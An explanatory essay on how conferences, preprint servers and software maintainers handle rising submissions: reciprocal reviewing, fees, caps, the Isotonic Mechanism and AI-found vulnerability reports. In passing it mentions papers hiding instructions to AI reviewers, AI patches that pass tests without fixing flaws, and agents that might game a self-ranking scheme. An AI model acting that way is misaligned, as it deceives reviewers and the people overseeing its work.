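Choosing which outputs people check makes better use of their time, but it doesn't slow the arrival of new outputs. Whoever submits an output gains if it passes, while other people spend their time checking it. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that each paper submitted to NeurIPS requires six hours of reviewing (three reviews of two hours each), or about 184,000 hours for the 30,709 papers submitted in 2026.

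Suppose acceptance is worth 200 hours of work to an author, preparing a paper for submission takes four hours, and reviewers spend six hours on it. Submitting is then worthwhile for the author if the chance of acceptance is above 4/200, or 2%. If the author also had to bear the six hours of reviewing, the chance would have to be above 5%, so papers with a chance between 2% and 5% are worth submitting only because others do the reviewing. If AI cuts the preparation to half an hour, the two thresholds become 0.25% and 3.25%, and the author's share of the total hours falls from 40% to 8%.

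### Reviews in return for reviews

The simplest remedy is to require authors to review other papers in return. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that each paper's authors had to nominate one qualified author as a reciprocal reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers had to review or help organise the conference. To qualify, an author must have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers in the field. ICML aimed for five or six papers per reviewer and refused requests for a lighter load.

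A reciprocal reviewer does five or six reviews, more than the 3.8 or so that one submission used. But the quota is per person, so someone nominated on three papers still does only five or six reviews, while the three papers use about eleven. Some papers supply no reviewer because conferences exempt those without a qualified author. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no reciprocal reviewer.

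At ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main conferences on language technology, submissions rose 62% to 17,087 between the January and May 2026 cycles, while the number of reviewers rose 23% to 10,636. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), the organisers explain that they raised the reviewing load of authors with several papers after the deadline and also accepted less qualified reviewers. They conceded that this might lower the quality of reviews. They also let authors withdraw without the usual penalty, so those who didn't want to do the extra reviewing could leave.

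Arbuzov and colleagues propose a reviewing duty that grows with each submission. Every paper names one author, who needs no record of publication, to do as much reading as the paper requires. To reduce the reading, the named authors first rank short summaries in sets of ten, and only the top papers get full reviews. This takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of six. In a simulation, the design accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under today's system. However, the simulation assumes that inexperienced authors judge as reliably as current reviewers, and that ranking a summary is as informative as a full review. Nobody has measured either at a machine learning conference. Most rejected authors would also get no written review.

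### Making co-authors answer for each other

A duty to review achieves little if people do it badly. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* therefore allows the organisers to reject every paper by an author who neglects reviewing, and they have used such penalties, rejecting 497 papers over reviewers' use of AI. If a paper contains hidden instructions to AI reviewers or worthless AI-generated text, or presents a thin slice of work that its authors have spread over many papers, ICML may also reject all papers by any of its authors, including those who knew nothing about it.

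Suppose a professor has twelve papers, each with a different student, and each student has a 1% chance of breaking a rule. The chance that at least one does is 11%, and all twelve papers are then at risk. This gives the professor a strong reason to supervise, but eleven innocent students can lose their work because of one who broke the rule. The threat is weakest against someone whose only submission had almost no chance of being accepted.

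ICLR 2026 linked the penalty to nominations. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?*, describe the policy as rejecting any paper whose nominated reviewer turns out to be irresponsible, and work out how authors should respond. Let *p*(*j*) be the probability that author *j* is irresponsible, and let *x*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if paper *i* nominates author *j* and 0 otherwise. The authors want to

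minimise the sum of *p*(*j*) × *x*(*i*, *j*), with exactly one nominated author per paper.

The solution is to nominate the most reliable co-author on each paper. If a professor with *p* = 1% has ten papers, each with a different student with *p* = 2%, nominating the professor every time loses 0.1 papers on average, and nominating the students loses 0.2. But nominating the professor every time also creates a 1% chance of losing all ten papers at once. Song and colleagues therefore limit how many papers the same person can be nominated for. With a limit of five, the professor covers five papers and students cover the rest, for an average loss of 0.15. A strict limit can be impossible to meet, as when someone is the sole author of five papers and the limit is two, so they also study a version that adds a penalty for each nomination over the limit.

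The analysis treats irresponsibility as a fixed trait, although the policy exists to change it. A professor whose neglect would sink ten papers has ten times as much reason to be careful. The bigger problem for organisers is that the cautious choice supplies so few reviews. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, an author on three or more papers must review at least six, and every paper needs one author who reviews at least three. If the professor is the designated reviewer for all ten papers, the group owes six reviews. If ten qualified students take that role instead, they owe three each and the professor still owes six. The total is then 36, roughly the number that ten papers need.

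### Charging for submissions

A fee takes senders' money instead of their time. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a fee of 100 US dollars per submission for the 2026 edition of a large AI conference, with the proceeds supporting reviewers. The conference waives the fee only when none of the paper's authors appear on another submission. An author with one free paper who adds a second therefore pays 200 dollars, because the first loses its waiver.

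At the estimated six hours per paper, a 100-dollar fee covers about 17 dollars per hour of reviewing, so authors still don't pay the full cost. The fee also deters few of them, since an author with a 5% chance of acceptance will pay it if acceptance is worth at least 2,000 dollars to them.

Submission fees are common at leading economics journals. In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) found that 113 of 500 journals charged one, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. Fourie points out that rejected papers usually move down to the next journal, where they need referees again. A fee therefore reduces total refereeing only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports.

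### Limiting submissions

Caps on submissions are spreading faster. ICLR's 2027 rules limit each author to 20 papers, and to one paper that has no author qualified to review. Organisers reject any excess at random, which gives authors a reason to choose their best papers themselves. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, has a 2027 limit of 12, or three for authors without an earlier acceptance at a leading conference. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that *The Accounting Review* allows eight new papers in any 24 months, and that *California Management Review* added fees in September 2026 because its caps had not been enough.

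The early evidence on effects is discouraging. arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the figure two years earlier, and Gault (2026) reports that its moderators were struggling to keep up. On October 1 it began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month proves little, because submissions might have risen further without the cap, but most submitters probably never reached the limit.

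ICLR's cap of 20 will also affect few people, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule for new authors and two stricter limits:

| Limit | Reviewing hours saved | Best 3% of papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
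| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors made up about 29% of all authors in the simulation, so the rules based on past acceptance fall mostly on them. This looks unfair partly because the simulation gives newcomers the same ability as everyone else, whereas ICLR's data suggest that newcomers' papers are weaker on average. Of the 2026 papers with no author qualified to review, ICLR rejected a quarter before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The rule may therefore select better than the simulation implies, but ICLR stresses that many of these papers were excellent, and the rule doesn't separate them from the weaker ones.

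Authors can get around a cap by changing who is listed on a paper. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that prolific authors would take their names off lower-priority papers and let their co-authors submit them. The rule for new authors encourages them to add names instead, since a newcomer with two papers gains by listing a qualified stranger on one of them. ICLR acknowledges that the rule encourages "gift authorships" and asks people to report them.

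Lawford compares caps with fees in a model where each author has *M* papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and knows which are best. If a cap allows *K* papers, their average value is

1 − (*K* + 1)/(2(*M* + 1)).

With ten papers and a cap of two, this average is 0.86. If a fee deters all authors equally and brings in the same number of papers, they submit those worth more than 0.8, which average 0.90. The fee does better because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four. But 100 dollars surely means more to a student than to a company laboratory. In this example, the cap does better once authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

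As papers become easier to write, a submission fee is more likely to shut out the authors who most mind paying, because the fee needed to limit submissions rises with the number of papers people could send. Suppose the same fee bothers half of the authors twice as much as it bothers the rest. Once everyone has at least eight papers, a fee that holds submissions to an average of two per author stops that half from submitting anything.

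A cap works well only if authors can tell which of their papers are best. They seem to rank their papers in roughly the right order, even though they overrate them. Lawford cites a survey at a large conference in which authors typically estimated a 70% chance of acceptance for their papers, but only about 25% were accepted. Yet authors' rankings of their own ICML papers predicted later citations better than review scores did.

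### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a way to use this knowledge in 2021. Under the Isotonic Mechanism, authors with several papers rank them from best to worst, and software changes the review scores as little as possible to fit the ranking. If *y*(*i*) is the review score of paper *i* and *r*(*i*) the adjusted score, the software chooses the values of *r* that

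minimise the sum of (*r*(*i*) − *y*(*i*))², with no paper scoring below one that its author ranked lower.

Suppose reviewers give an author's two papers 5 and 7. If the author ranks the second paper higher, the scores already fit the ranking and stay as they are. If the author ranks the first higher, the closest scores that fit are 6 and 6. The total is 12 either way, so authors can shift points between their papers but can't raise the total.

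An author may still be tempted to lie. Su proved that honest ranking is best if authors know the true order, reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, and the value of a score to the author is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. For example, suppose a score is worth its square, the second paper is better, and reviewers give the better paper the 7 in 70% of cases and the 5 in the rest.

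- An honest ranking leaves correctly ordered scores alone (5² + 7² = 74) and evens out reversed ones (6² + 6² = 72), for an average of 0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 72 = 73.4.
- A false ranking evens out the correct scores and leaves the reversed ones alone, for an average of 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 74 = 72.6.

Convexity is plausible for an author who hopes for an award, because the highest scores then matter most, but it fails for one who only counts acceptances. If the conference accepts every paper with at least 6 points, an author whose papers score 5 and 7 gets one accepted, but a false ranking can change both scores to 6 and get both accepted. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, acknowledge this risk but note that conferences rarely apply such a strict threshold. Authors may also favour a paper by a graduating student, or submit low-effort papers just to have more to rank, which would add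 to reviewers' workload.

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports a test in which researchers asked authors who had submitted at least two papers to rank them. They asked just after the submission deadline and said nothing would depend on the answers. Of the 4,505 eligible authors, 1,331 ranked their papers, according to *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023). Papers have no true score, so the researchers measured how close the scores came to what reviewers would give on average. Scores adjusted using the rankings were consistently closer than the original ones.

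Several commentators objected that prolific authors gain more, because a longer ranking contains more information. The average squared errors support them:

| Papers ranked by the author | Original scores | Isotonic Mechanism | Isotonic Mechanism within each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| 17 (two authors only) | 2.16 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The mechanism cut the error by 15% for authors with two papers and by 54% for those with 17. Su and colleagues reply that a more accurate score doesn't favour its author, since the adjustment can lower the score as well as raise it. They also average the adjusted scores from all of a paper's authors, which reduces the influence of the most prolific authors, and they can split long rankings by topic. With splitting, the error falls by 18% and 38% for the same two groups, and still by about 21% overall.

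This answers the charge of favouritism reasonably well, but accuracy also matters in itself. An author whose good paper got a careless review wants the error corrected, and the mechanism can correct it only if at least one of the paper's authors has another submission. At ICML 2023, this requirement excluded 23% of papers.

The ICML 2026 organisers used the rankings cautiously. If a paper's scores differed sharply from its author's ranking, they flagged the paper for the area chair. An author gains much less from a false ranking when a person still makes the decision. Su and colleagues were also running a randomised experiment at the conference on the effect of longer rankings, and expected to report results by the end of the year.

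### Flaws found faster than people can check them

Software maintainers face the same imbalance with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for such reports in January 2026, after the project received many poor ones written by AI. This lowers the sender's gain rather than raising their cost, but it also removes a reward for people who find real flaws.

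AI reports have since become much better. Anthropic says in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" and now receive high-quality reports. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software. By October the project had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had checked only about 6,000 by hand.

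Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of it by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On November 2, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures that Openwall (2026) quotes. Reports had therefore more than tripled, while fixes had little more than doubled.

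The figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) don't establish Garrity's conclusion that the project is failing. Anthropic added most of the public entries after early September, so maintainers had little time to act on them. Garrity also counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed, which suggests that the ledger misses some fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. But the delay is still a problem. Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and Garrity thinks this is because other people find the same flaws while the reports wait.

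Anthropic initially had people check its findings before sending them, so it took on much of the work. Its new scanning service instead lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. For example, of the 34 reports Stenberg received on curl, 19 described no vulnerability, six described real but minor ones, and nine still awaited a verdict. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings overall are correct, but false alarms may be unusually common in curl because experts have already searched it so thoroughly.

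This is fairer than an uninvited pull request because maintainers have consented to the reports and can stop asking for them if they aren't worth the time. Requiring senders to attach a repair would be of limited help, because the maintainer would then have to check the repair as well as the report. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two AI models repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else, and some repairs passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. A small program that demonstrates the flaw would be more useful, because it takes the sender some effort and the maintainer can just run it.

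### Who pays when the author is a model

ICLR's 2026 policy held authors responsible for a language model's outputs, and arXiv suspends authors for a year if their paper contains unchecked ones. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. This standard protects honest authors, but it catches only people too careless to remove such evidence. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

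Penalties are harder to apply in open software, where a banned operator can open another account in minutes. A refundable deposit would not depend on reputation. Suppose a correct report is worth 500 euros to its sender, and the sender forfeits a deposit *D* if it proves baseless. Someone whose reports are right with probability *a* sends them only if

500*a* > (1 − *a*)*D*.

A deposit of 21 euros, forfeited if the report is rejected, is just enough to deter a sender who is right 4% of the time. A sender who is right 80% of the time loses only about 4 euros per report on average, whereas a flat fee would cost both the same. The forfeited money should not go to whoever judges the reports, because they would then profit from rejecting them. Even 21 euros could put off a volunteer who found a real flaw by chance and isn't sure of it.

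Requiring contributors to review others' work in return for having their own reviewed works less well when agents write the code. An operator who doesn't understand the agent's code can't usefully review anyone else's, and letting the agent do the reviewing would only add another AI check. The problem is easier to solve inside a company, where managers can charge reviewers' time to the budget of the team that runs the agent, giving that team a reason to hold back weak changes.

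A cap might suit agents even better than people, because agents can easily produce many versions. By Lawford's formula, the best of 20 versions has an average value of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for one chosen at random. But an agent gains nothing from writing 20 if it can't tell the good ones from the bad.

The case for trusting an author's ranking is that authors know things reviewers don't and, under Su's conditions, gain by being honest. Neither reason applies easily to a model. The principal can usually read the agent's full record of its work, so the agent may have little private knowledge to reveal. A model trained to get as many changes approved as possible may also act like an author who only counts acceptances, and who therefore benefits when scores of 5 and 7 become 6 and 6. Finally, a model's ranking may repeat an AI reviewer's mistakes, especially if both are built on the same model.

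A principal can test an agent's ranking of its outputs instead of relying on incentives. People could judge 100 random pairs without seeing how the agent ranked them. If the agent had put the better output first in 80 pairs, its true rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%, and its ranking would be good enough to decide what people should read first. As with random checks of an AI reviewer, the pairs need to include versions that the agent would have held back, and the test must be repeated for each new model.
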